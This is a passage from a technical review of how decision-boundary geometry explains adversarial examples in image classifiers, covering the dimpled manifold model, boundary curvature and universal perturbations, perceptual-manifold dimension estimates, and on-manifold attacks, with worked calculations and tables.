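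Melamed and colleagues present their theorem on two-layer networks as theoretical support for the dimpled manifold model. The theorem explains why the boundary is closer to the data than it needs to be, but not why training would bring it closer, since in their setting the boundary starts close and generally moves away. Before training, the network's score at an input of length √d is typically about 0.7. With the off-subspace gradient of 0.67 from the earlier example, the boundary is then about 1 away at right angles to the data. Training raises the score but cannot change the frozen weights, so the distance grows to about 7 by the time the score reaches 4.6, if the number of active neurons stays the same.

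The measured fall on CIFAR-10 shows that deeper networks behave differently. Their gradients must grow faster than their leads in the early epochs, at least on average. The two-layer theorem also does not rule out clinging in the toy problems where Shamir and colleagues saw the boundary move. In their three-dimensional example, the data plane lies at height 0.5 instead of passing through the origin, so every input has a third coordinate of 0.5 and the weights on that coordinate receive gradients. Training can therefore change both the boundary's height and the steepness of the score perpendicular to the plane.

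For photographs, measuring the angle between the gradient and the manifold at each epoch, and comparing it with the angle expected by chance, would be more informative than tracking the average distance alone.

Another objection is to treating clinging as a separate phase that depends on where the images are but not on how they are labelled. Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, and it became vulnerable only when some of the training labels were wrong. Shamir and colleagues can reply that dimples offer no advantage in such an easy task, but then clinging would depend on the labels.

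### Deeper dimples and flatter boundaries

The effect of adversarial training on curvature is a more direct test of the model. On their project page, *Dimpled Manifold Model* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe deeper dimples as the main effect of adversarial training, and in their paper they add that the boundary has to make sharper turns. But Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images.

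These results may be compatible, because the boundary need not bend most sharply at the point nearest to an image. Paiton and colleagues note that where the boundary curves around an image, as at the bottom of a dimple, its radius of curvature at the nearest point cannot be smaller than its distance from the image. Otherwise the sides of the dimple would be closer to the image than the bottom. Curvature in this direction can therefore be at most 10 for a boundary 0.1 away and at most 2 for one 0.5 away.

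For a simple example, suppose that cats and dogs alternate along a line on the sheet, a distance of 1 apart, and the boundary is a wave of depth A:

$$h(u) = -A\cos(\pi u).$$

A cat at u = 0 is directly above the bottom of a dimple, where the curvature is Aπ². Once A exceeds 1/π, or about 0.32, the nearest part of the boundary is the side of the dimple instead of the bottom.

| Depth of dimple | Boundary distance | Curvature at nearest point | Curvature at bottom |
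|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 9.9 |

Deepening the dimple from 0.25 to 1 makes its bottom curve four times as sharply, but the boundary becomes almost flat at the nearest point. Measurements at the nearest points could therefore miss the sharper bends.

This probably does not fully explain the flattening on CIFAR-10. On-manifold attacks on the ordinary network needed perturbations with an average length of 1.87. If that is half the distance between neighbouring cats and dogs in the example, they are about 3.7 apart, and the nearest boundary point moves to the side only when the dimples are more than about 1.2 deep. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training increased the typical boundary distance from about 0.1 to somewhat more than 0.5, so many of the dimples are probably too shallow to move the nearest point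 sideways.

Wider dimples would also be flatter, because a dimple's curvature at the bottom is proportional to its depth divided by the square of its width. However, a dimple five times as deep would have to be more than twice as wide to have a lower curvature. With dimples that wide, the network would have to stop bending its boundary around many small clusters of images, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 95% to 91%.

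A more promising way to reconcile the results is to separate the boundary's curvature along the manifold from its curvature in other directions. Dimples curve the boundary only along the manifold, perhaps in a few dozen of the 3,071 principal directions for a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training could lower the overall curvature by removing irregularities in the other directions, while increasing the curvature along the manifold. The dimpled manifold model does not predict such irregularities, however, so its account of adversarial training would be incomplete. If adversarial training also flattened the boundary along the manifold at the bottoms of the dimples, without widening the dimples, the claim that it mainly deepens them would be wrong.

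## The view that the boundary is curved in a few shared directions

In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary bends differently around each image. In a series of papers that began in 2016, Alhussein Fawzi, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Pascal Frossard and their co-workers described a boundary that, near a natural image, is almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. These few directions are largely the same from one image to the next. Their account does not refer to the data manifold. It mainly explains why one fixed perturbation can fool a network on most images.

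### How flat the boundary has to be

The √(n/k) rule for an attacker confined to k random directions out of n also holds for a curved boundary, as Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016, provided that the boundary bends little enough. They measured the bending by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes. At each point, they took the largest ball on either side that touches the boundary without crossing it, and kept the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a single sharp bend makes κ large. For an image at a distance r from the boundary, their condition is

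$$\kappa\, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{k}{n},$$

where ζ is a correction factor of at least 1, which is close to 1 when k is large. The attacker then needs between 0.875 and 1.45 times the flat prediction, apart from similar corrections, with high probability.

A rough calculation shows where the ratio k/n comes from. The confined attack moves a distance of about r√(n/k), nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a distance T in that direction, a boundary with curvature κ bends by about κT²/2, which here is κr²n/(2k). The condition keeps this bend below a tenth of r.

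Under this requirement, for a CIFAR-10 image 0.3 from the boundary and an attacker with 31 directions, κ can be at most 0.0067, a radius of curvature of at least 150. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most about 55 apart, so the boundary would have to be practically flat across the whole space of images.

The prediction based on a flat boundary was more accurate for larger networks than for LeNet. For VGG-F and VGG-19, two ImageNet networks, perturbations confined to a hundredth of the dimensions were on average 1.04 times as long as predicted. The directions do not have to be strictly random. Fawzi and colleagues used only combinations of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and still found an invisible perturbation that changed the label.

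They plotted slices through the boundary instead of computing κ, which is difficult in high dimensions. Each slice lay in a plane containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundary looked nearly straight except at junctions, where the regions of several classes meet. The theorem avoids junctions by treating each pair of classes separately. The slices and the measured lengths show that the boundary bends little on average, but they don't establish that κ is small, because a random direction would usually miss a rare direction in which the boundary bends strongly. Low average bending is probably all that the √(n/k) rule needs in practice.

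### What curvature adds

A boundary in two dimensions shows what a curved direction gives an attacker. Place an image at the origin, with the boundary above it at height

$$z = r - \frac{c}{2}\,t^2,$$

where t is the sideways position, c is the curvature at the nearest point, and r = 0.3. If c = 0, the boundary is a horizontal line, and an attacker who moves only sideways never reaches it. If c = 1, the boundary comes down to meet the attacker at t = √(2r/c) ≈ 0.77.

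| Curvature c | Sideways distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0 | never reached |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 |

The attacker meets the boundary whether it moves left or right, because the curve comes down on both sides. If c is negative, the boundary bends away, and an attacker moving sideways again never meets it.

The table stops at c = 3.3 because c cannot exceed 1/r if r is the true distance to the boundary. The same limit applies at the bottom of a dimple. With c = 5, for example, the nearest point would be on the side of the curve, at t = 0.2, only 0.28 away. At the limit c = 1/r, the sideways distance is √2 times r, so in this example a purely sideways attack is always at least 1.4 times as long as the shortest attack.

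### One perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single small vector v that changes a network's label for most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. If the current v doesn't change the label of an image x, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes x + v across the boundary, and adds this change to v. It then shrinks v if necessary to stay within the size limit, and continues until v changes the labels of enough images in the set.

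They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 others. With changes of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, the perturbation changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of the test images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of the test images. A perturbation made for one network also worked on others. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five.

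Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five more epochs with these perturbations added to half of the images, a new perturbation fooled VGG-F on 76% of images, down from 94%. A second round brought no further improvement.

On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels at a length of 2,000, while random noise of that length changed 10%. Images have an average length of 50,000 on this scale, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. These results suggest that the boundary's orientation near one image is related to its orientation near others, because otherwise a fixed vector would do no better than random noise.

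They therefore collected, for each of many images, the shortest perturbation that changed its label. Each such perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where it crosses. These perpendicular directions lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. Adding a random vector of length 2,000, drawn from the span of the subspace's 100 main directions, changed the labels of 38% of new images.

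That figure does not require curvature. An estimate of 20,000 for random noise implies a boundary distance of about 50. If the boundary were flat and every normal lay within the 100 directions, the random vector would typically move an image about 200 towards or away from the boundary, and would cross it for about 40% of images. The calculation ignores that images differ in their distance from the boundary and that each has many rival classes, but it shows that similar normals could account for much of the effect.

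### The flat and curved models

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues compared two models of the boundary near natural images. Both of their theorems assume that all images are the same distance r from the boundary.

In the flat model, all the normals lie in, or close to, a k-dimensional subspace. If they lie in it exactly, there is a vector v of length at most

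$$\frac{r\sqrt{e\,k}}{q}$$

such that either x + v or x − v gets a different label from x, for all but a share q of the images. The theorem cannot promise that the same sign works for every image. If a flat boundary separates two equally common classes, a step that carries one class across it moves the other further away, so a fixed vector can fool the classifier on only half of the images.

The curved model drops the assumption about the normals. Instead, it assumes a k-dimensional subspace in which the boundary bends towards almost every image, in almost every direction, at least as sharply as a circle of radius 1/c. Translated into the notation of the example above, the theorem gives a vector of length at most

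$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{c}} + \frac{2}{c}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/q)}{k}}$$

that changes the labels of all but a share q of the images, apart from those for which the curvature assumption fails. The first term is the sideways distance from the example. The second allows for the chance that a random vector in the subspace leans away from the boundary near some image, so that it has to travel further before the boundary bends down to meet it.

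For r = 0.3, c = 1 and a failure share of 20%, the two limits are:

| Dimension of the subspace k | Flat model | Curved model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.2 |

The flat limit grows with k because a random vector in a larger subspace has a smaller component along any one normal. The curved limit shrinks with k because it depends on the vector's chance component along the normal, which gets smaller. At k = 100, the flat limit exceeds 17, the length at which random noise typically crosses the boundary for a CIFAR-10 image at this distance, so the theorem is of no use there.

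To test the curved model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature of LeNet's decision boundary at the points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept the directions in which the boundary bent most towards the images on average. The boundary also curved towards new images in these directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed nearly 85% of labels, though they were only a fifth as long as the noise needed to fool LeNet on most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well, but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

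They also plotted the boundary along universal perturbations that the older algorithm had produced without using curvature. The boundary curved strongly towards the images in those directions and was very flat in random ones. The curved directions of LeNet partly overlapped with those of NiN, a network of a different design, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer. Because there is a whole subspace of curved directions, an attacker can choose other perturbations, which would also explain why training on a few achieved so little.

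### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined all the principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, again for LeNet and NiN. For a unit direction v along the boundary, the curvature is

$$\frac{v^{T} H v}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert},$$

where F is the rival class's lead over the image's own class, and the matrix H of its second derivatives records how the gradient changes from place to place. Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero. The remaining ones included both signs, with a bias towards negative values, a bias that Paiton and colleagues also found in 2026 with a corrected formula.

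Negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image. The bias toward negative curvature concerns the average over thousands of directions, so it is compatible with the curved model, which needs positive curvature only in a small subspace.

The sign depends on the side from which one looks. A boundary that bends away from a photograph bends towards a point just across it, in the same way that a bowl is hollow from above and rounded from below. The average curvature should therefore be negative for an original photograph and positive for a copy that an attack has pushed slightly over the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues report that this sign correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. (The labels in their table of results have the signs the other way round from the text, apparently by mistake.)

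Computing every principal curvature is too slow for ImageNet, so they estimated the average from randomly chosen directions. They also measured it at the image itself rather than at the nearest boundary point. With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. Choosing the class whose boundary had the highest curvature also recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images with GoogLeNet and 74% with VGG-19.

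The detector was less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as long. This is a serious weakness in a defence, since an attacker can easily overshoot the boundary. The results are still useful as evidence about geometry, because they show the same asymmetry in large networks whose full set of curvatures nobody had computed.

Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They combined the most curved directions for 100 training images and found that the boundary near unseen images was much more curved in the main shared directions than in random ones. The first few of these shared directions look like small patches of stripes. Noise confined to the 200 main shared directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise of the same size that avoided them.

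Another experiment in the paper is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues picked 1,000 pairs, each with a real image of one class and an adversarial example that CaffeNet assigned to the same class. They searched for a path between the two along which the label never changed, and found one every time. The adversarial examples therefore seem to belong to the same large region as the real images of the target class.

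### What curvature is needed to explain

Ordinary adversarial examples do not require a curved boundary, since a flat one can also lie close to an image. Curvature also cannot explain why the boundary is close, because the limit c ≤ 1/r allows it to bend strongly towards an image only where it is already near. In a footnote to their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, including Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, similarly concede that how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape. They add that in networks the curved directions merely seem to coincide with the vulnerable ones.

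Resistance to random noise does not require curvature either, since it follows from flatness in most directions. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, noise ten times as long as the attack succeeded more often than it would with a flat boundary. The measured average curvature does not help to explain this, because it bends the boundary away from the image, which should make noise less effective. A slight average curvature towards the image could in principle help to explain it. For a boundary 0.3 away, a curvature of 0.025 would be enough, because noise of length 3 moves far enough sideways to bring the boundary 0.11 closer.

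Universal perturbations are the strongest evidence for the curvature view. Similar normals explain why a fixed vector fools a classifier more often than random noise does, but curvature explains why that vector can work with the same sign for images on both sides of a boundary, and why vectors from the curved subspace worked better than vectors from the subspace of normals.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the curved directions also contain a large part of the normals. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of each kind of vector lies within the 200 shared curved directions. The table gives the figures for LeNet.

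| Vector | Share of length within the 200 directions | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 1% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 41% |

A random vector from these directions therefore moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary about two and a half times as far as ordinary noise of the same length. The successful universal perturbations were a fifth as long as the noise needed to fool the network on most images, so alignment with the normals would account for about half of the required movement, and curvature could account for the rest. This estimate is rough because the two papers constructed their curved subspaces in slightly different ways.

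The account does not explain why training puts the boundary so close to the images or why the boundary bends in these directions. The middle row of the table suggests a link with Tanay and Griffin's tilting, since photographs differ from one another less in the curved directions than in random ones. But most of the difference between two photographs comes from large areas of light and dark, so the result does not show that adding a small striped pattern takes a photograph off the data manifold.

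## The view that each class region fills too many dimensions

The accounts so far describe the decision boundary near realistic images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli instead study the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They report that this set extends in nearly every direction of the image space, whereas photographs of the class vary in only a few. They propose that this is why adversarial examples exist, since a "cat" set that extends in almost every direction should pass close to any image, including any photograph of a dog.

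They call the set a perceptual manifold. For a class c, it contains every image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to which the network assigns a probability p(c | x) above 0.9. The word "exponential" in the title refers to volume. In d dimensions, a cube with sides of length 2 holds 2^d unit cubes, so a set with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more images than one with twenty.

### Sampling the set and estimating its dimension

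Salvatore and colleagues collect samples by gradient ascent. Each sample starts as random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Small steps then increase the log-probability of the class, with pixel values clipped to stay within that range. The ascent stops once the network's confidence exceeds 90%.

The participation ratio estimates the dimension from how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal axes of the samples, then

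$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is exactly k when the variance is equal in k directions and zero elsewhere. It is less than k when those k variances are unequal. For example, two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give a ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of samples within a small distance r of a given sample grows like r^d, so the two distances are almost equal when d is large. The ratio of the larger to the smaller exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so half of the samples have a ratio above 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.0014 in five hundred. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the large values below are lower bounds.

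| Network and image size | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 3,072 values | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, 3,072 values | 10–11 | 2,650 | 21–23 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, 150,528 values | 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |
| CLIP, 150,528 values | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | at least 3,450 |

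CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its perceptual manifold for a text as all images whose similarity to that text is at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The manifold for a string of random letters had the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and images sampled from both looked like noise.

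That threshold is very strict. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores 0.25. An ordinary photograph of a bedroom would therefore usually fall outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for bedrooms, so the comparison is between photographs and a set of images that includes hardly any photographs.

### Eighteen networks of different robustness

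If excess dimensions cause vulnerability, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy against a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Both dimension estimates fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce them. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250 and the two-neighbour estimate about 150. A group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

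Samples from four of the networks show how the images change:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Appearance of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | these two classes recognisable |
| 71% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | these three classes recognisable |

The decline is very uneven. A network with 43% robust accuracy still has classes that extend in nearly all dimensions by this measure, so a network can be quite robust even when its classes have far more dimensions than the set of photographs.

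The recognisable samples are striking because the ascent started from noise and only the network's gradients shaped them. They are less convincing as evidence that low dimension produces human-like perception, because large coherent shapes make neighbouring pixels vary together, which itself lowers the participation ratio. The samples' main directions of variation also hardly match those of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues measured the angles between the two sets and found that even the most robust networks were only slightly better aligned than chance.

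They also measured how far each sample had moved from its starting noise. The average squared distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 for those with the lowest. When the samples started from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but the networks ranked in much the same order, so the pattern is not specific to noise.

### The ellipsoid model

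A toy model is meant to explain why a set with more dimensions should be closer. It replaces the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred on a random point in the cube of possible images. The difference between two random pixel values has an average square of 1/6, so each of the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance from a random image. Within the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. This gives

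$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{n-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where the effective radius R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3.

| Dimensions d | First term | Second term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 0 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 21.7 |
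| 1,500 | 262 | 0 | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 3.3 |

The paper puts the squared distance for all 3,072 dimensions at about 50 rather than 11. Solving directly for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these semi-axes gives 52, so 50 is about right for the ellipsoid and the formula is too low by a factor of nearly five. The error arises because the formula's effective radius is a root mean square, which gives most weight to the long axes, while whether a point lies inside an ellipsoid depends most on the short ones.

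A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. Salvatore and colleagues compare this with the distance between two random images, 22.6, and by that standard it is short. But the ordinary network tested by Paiton and colleagues fails on nearly all test images at a distance of 0.25, so the model's predicted distance is too large by a factor of around thirty. Even if the second term were zero, a single missing dimension would put the ellipsoid about 0.4 from a typical image, and the twelve dimensions missing from an estimate of 3,060 would put it 1.4 away.

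The remaining distance also reveals little about the network. If a perceptual manifold contained every possible image, the true distance would be zero. An ellipsoid with the same variance in every direction would be a ball of radius 16, but the formula would put it at a squared distance of 44 from a random image, because the model centres the ball on a random point instead of the middle of the cube.

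The model also fails for robust networks. It gives a squared distance of at most 512, the value for a single random point, but the ascent travelled about 600. Salvatore and colleagues note that the measured distances are upper bounds, and here the ascent probably missed much closer images.

A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, far beyond the range of adversarial attacks on these networks. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.7. Within that range, the network with 71% robust accuracy misclassifies the other 29% of test images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. Paiton and colleagues' network, adversarially trained against a different kind of attack, is only 2.7% accurate against perturbations of length 2. An adversarial example needs only to give a wrong class the highest score, not 90% confidence. Many adversarial examples against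 robust networks may therefore lie outside every perceptual manifold.

### What the estimates measure

In the strict mathematical sense, every non-empty perceptual manifold has full dimension. A network's confidence changes continuously, so an image classified with 95% confidence can change slightly in any direction and stay above 90%. This is true of both robust and ordinary networks, and of people, who still see a cat in a photograph with a little added static. The estimates of 10 and 3,060 therefore describe how samples spread out, which depends on the sampling method.

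Salvatore and colleagues represented human classes with natural photographs, which are only a small part of what a person would recognise. Correcting for this narrows the gap but does not close it. If pixel values within a class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a participation ratio of 10, adding static with the same standard deviation raises the ratio to about 40. The two-neighbour estimate is more sensitive to static because it depends on small distances, where static can dominate.

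The starting noise matters more. With N samples, pure noise has a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{n}{1+n/N},$$

which is 3,063 for a million samples of 3,072 values, the number of samples in the CIFAR-10 experiments. No network is involved in this calculation, yet the result is practically the 3,060 measured for an ordinary network. The ascent barely moved the images, so they kept the dimension of the noise. If it had started from images of a single flat colour and again moved them only slightly, they would have varied mainly in three colour values, and the estimate would have been about 3.

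This weakens the second test, in which perceptual manifolds with higher dimensions were closer to random images. When the samples start as noise, a short distance to the perceptual manifold produces a high dimension estimate, so the method would create much of this relationship even if dimension had no effect on distance. The experiment does show that an ordinary network has high-confidence images of every class very close to almost any noise image. The puzzle of adversarial examples therefore extends to images that resemble nothing, but the experiment does not explain why the high-confidence images are so close.

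The fixed 90% threshold also makes the networks harder to compare. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident in their correct answers on test images, whereas robust networks are usually 60% to 70% confident. The ascent therefore has to push a robust network's images much further to reach the threshold, which gives it more opportunity to build visible structure and lower the participation ratio. Matching each network's threshold to its usual confidence would show how much of the trend depends on this.

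Some selection was also unavoidable. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks whose defences hide useful gradients, because sampling them would have taken far more computation. The ascent also failed for one class in each of two robust networks.

### Dimension is not volume

The argument that high dimension implies closeness relies on high-dimensional sets taking up a lot of space, but the participation ratio does not measure volume. Shrinking a set to a tenth of its width in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged, although in 3,072 dimensions it divides the volume by 10^3072. A set can also come close to every image while filling almost none of the space. Fitting an ellipsoid does not solve this problem, because the ellipsoid in the toy model has about 10^275 times the volume of the cube of possible images. Almost all of the ellipsoid therefore lies where no images exist.

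Volume does limit distance, as a theorem in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* makes precise. If a class region occupies a share V of the cube, then at most a share e^(−πε²) of the cube lies farther from it than

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}.$$

A region can fill very little of the cube and still be fairly close to nearly all of it. If a region fills a tenth of the cube, 99% of all possible images are within a distance of 2.1 from it. If it fills only 10^(−100) of the cube, 99% are within 9.8. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so these distances become tiny relative to the size of the cube as images get larger.

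The theorem could also bound the volume of a robust network's perceptual manifold, which Salvatore and colleagues did not measure. If at least half of all noise images really were more than 12 away from the manifold, which is half the distance that the ascent travelled, the manifold would have to fill less than 10^(−180) of the cube. The near-zero distances for ordinary networks put no lower limit on the volume of their manifolds, because a set of tiny volume spread finely through the cube would produce them too.

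But the theorem is about random points in the cube, and photographs are not random points. The same paper estimated how much space real classes occupy by fitting a box around many altered copies of each class's images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box filled about e^(−0.8n) of the cube, where n is 3,072, and the exponent grew faster than n at higher resolutions. For images confined to such a small share of the cube, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. A classifier could therefore have class regions close to nearly all noise and still keep its boundary well away from photographs. Volume alone does not explain why ordinary training does not produce such a classifier.

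### The opposite trend in earlier work

Fort and Ganguli had already found, with a different method, that high-confidence regions had more dimensions in better networks. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut the image space with random flat slices. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line usually meets a plane, but two lines usually miss each other. The dimension of the smallest slice that reliably meets a class region therefore estimates the region's codimension.

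Each slice passed through a training image of another class. Fort and colleagues searched within the slice for an image of the target class and recorded how many dimensions the slice needed for the network's confidence in that class to reach 50%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 were enough for every class, so by this estimate each class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. The researchers found no effect from choosing the starting images differently, which suggests that starting from noise does not fully explain the high dimension of ordinary networks' regions.

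In the slice method, however, the measured dimension also depends on distance. The theory behind it measures how large the class region looks from the starting image, and a region looks larger when it is closer. A region that comes close to the starting image is easy to hit with a small slice, so the method assigns it a high dimension. By the √(n/k) rule, if an attack in the full space has length 0.3, an attack confined to a random slice of 31 dimensions needs a length of only about 3, well within the range of possible images.

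Class regions had higher dimensions in networks that were wider or trained on more data, while training on random labels lowered the dimensions. Across many networks, those with higher dimensions were also more resistant to random noise and to the 15 kinds of corruption in a standard test set. This trend is the opposite of the one in the 2026 paper, although Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. The 2026 paper does not cite their work.

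Both results can be true because the networks differ in different ways in the two comparisons. The 2022 comparison mostly reflects how well ordinary training worked, whereas the 2026 comparison mostly reflects how strongly adversarial training flattened the network's response to small changes to its input. If so, dimension cannot be a general measure of robustness, because its relationship with robustness depends on what else varies between the networks.

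The correlation across 18 networks does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training could make confidence change more slowly as the input changes. This would increase the distance an attack has to cover and, separately, force gradient ascent to travel farther and produce less noisy images. Salvatore and colleagues say that other training methods could reduce the dimension directly, but they did not try one. Fort and colleagues' results suggest an easy test. They found that averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks improved accuracy and lowered the dimension of the class regions. For small numbers of networks, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number averaged. If excess dimensions cause vulnerability, such an average should also withstand larger adversarial perturbations than its members do, even though none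 of them was adversarially trained.

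## Whether on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors

Most of the accounts so far explain errors that lie a short step off the data manifold. Attacks can also find errors on the manifold, which a boundary that merely passes close to the data cannot cause. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argued in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that these are ordinary test errors found by searching, because each is a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong.

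### Four claims

Stutz and colleagues make four claims:

1. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold.
2. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
3. Robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images from the same source.
4. Robustness to ordinary attacks does not have to conflict with accuracy.

The third claim has two premises. An on-manifold adversarial example has non-zero probability under the data distribution, and a wrong answer on an input that this distribution can produce is a generalisation error. A network that generalises better should therefore have fewer on-manifold adversarial examples. The fourth claim builds on the first. If ordinary attacks leave the manifold, they produce inputs that never occur in a test set, so higher test accuracy should neither help nor harm the network on those inputs.

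The argument also needs a definition of adversarial examples that excludes images whose correct label has changed. If an attack turns a handwritten 5 into a real 6, then 6 is the correct classification. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an altered image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution.

### Attacks on known and learned manifolds

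Stutz and colleagues created the FONTS dataset so that they would know the manifold exactly. It consists of 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a program. Six numbers determine the transformation, so the manifold for a given letter and typeface has six dimensions, while the space of all images has 784. The on-manifold attack changes these six numbers instead of the pixels.

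For EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they had to learn the manifold. They trained a VAE-GAN for each class. This is an autoencoder trained alongside another network that learns to tell its output from real images, which forces it to produce more realistic ones. Its decoder, dec, turns a compressed form z, here ten numbers, back into an image. The attack looks for the change ζ to these numbers that most increases the classifier's loss:

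$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\bigr) \quad\text{with every } |\zeta_i|\le 0.3.$$

A separate decoder for each class is meant to preserve the correct label. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

To vary accuracy without changing anything else, they trained the same classifier on between 250 and 40,000 images, five times for each training set size. They measured robustness by the attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified test images that the attack can cause the classifier to misclassify.

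On FONTS, the point on the manifold closest to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, which supports the first claim. The perturbations were therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But a random perturbation would be too, because less than 1% of its squared length would lie along the manifold's six dimensions out of 784.

The evidence for the third claim is that test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. Stutz and colleagues plot one against the other but don't report a correlation coefficient. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST, where it was roughly linear when they limited the Euclidean length of the change to z. It also held for other network designs.

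The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the learned manifold, saying that its adversarial examples were not close enough to the errors the classifier makes on real images. That is plausible, but a weak link on any dataset with a learned manifold could be explained the same way, so FONTS, where the manifold is known, is the better test. But more training data could reduce both rates on FONTS even if the two kinds of error are different.

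### Training on on-manifold adversarial examples

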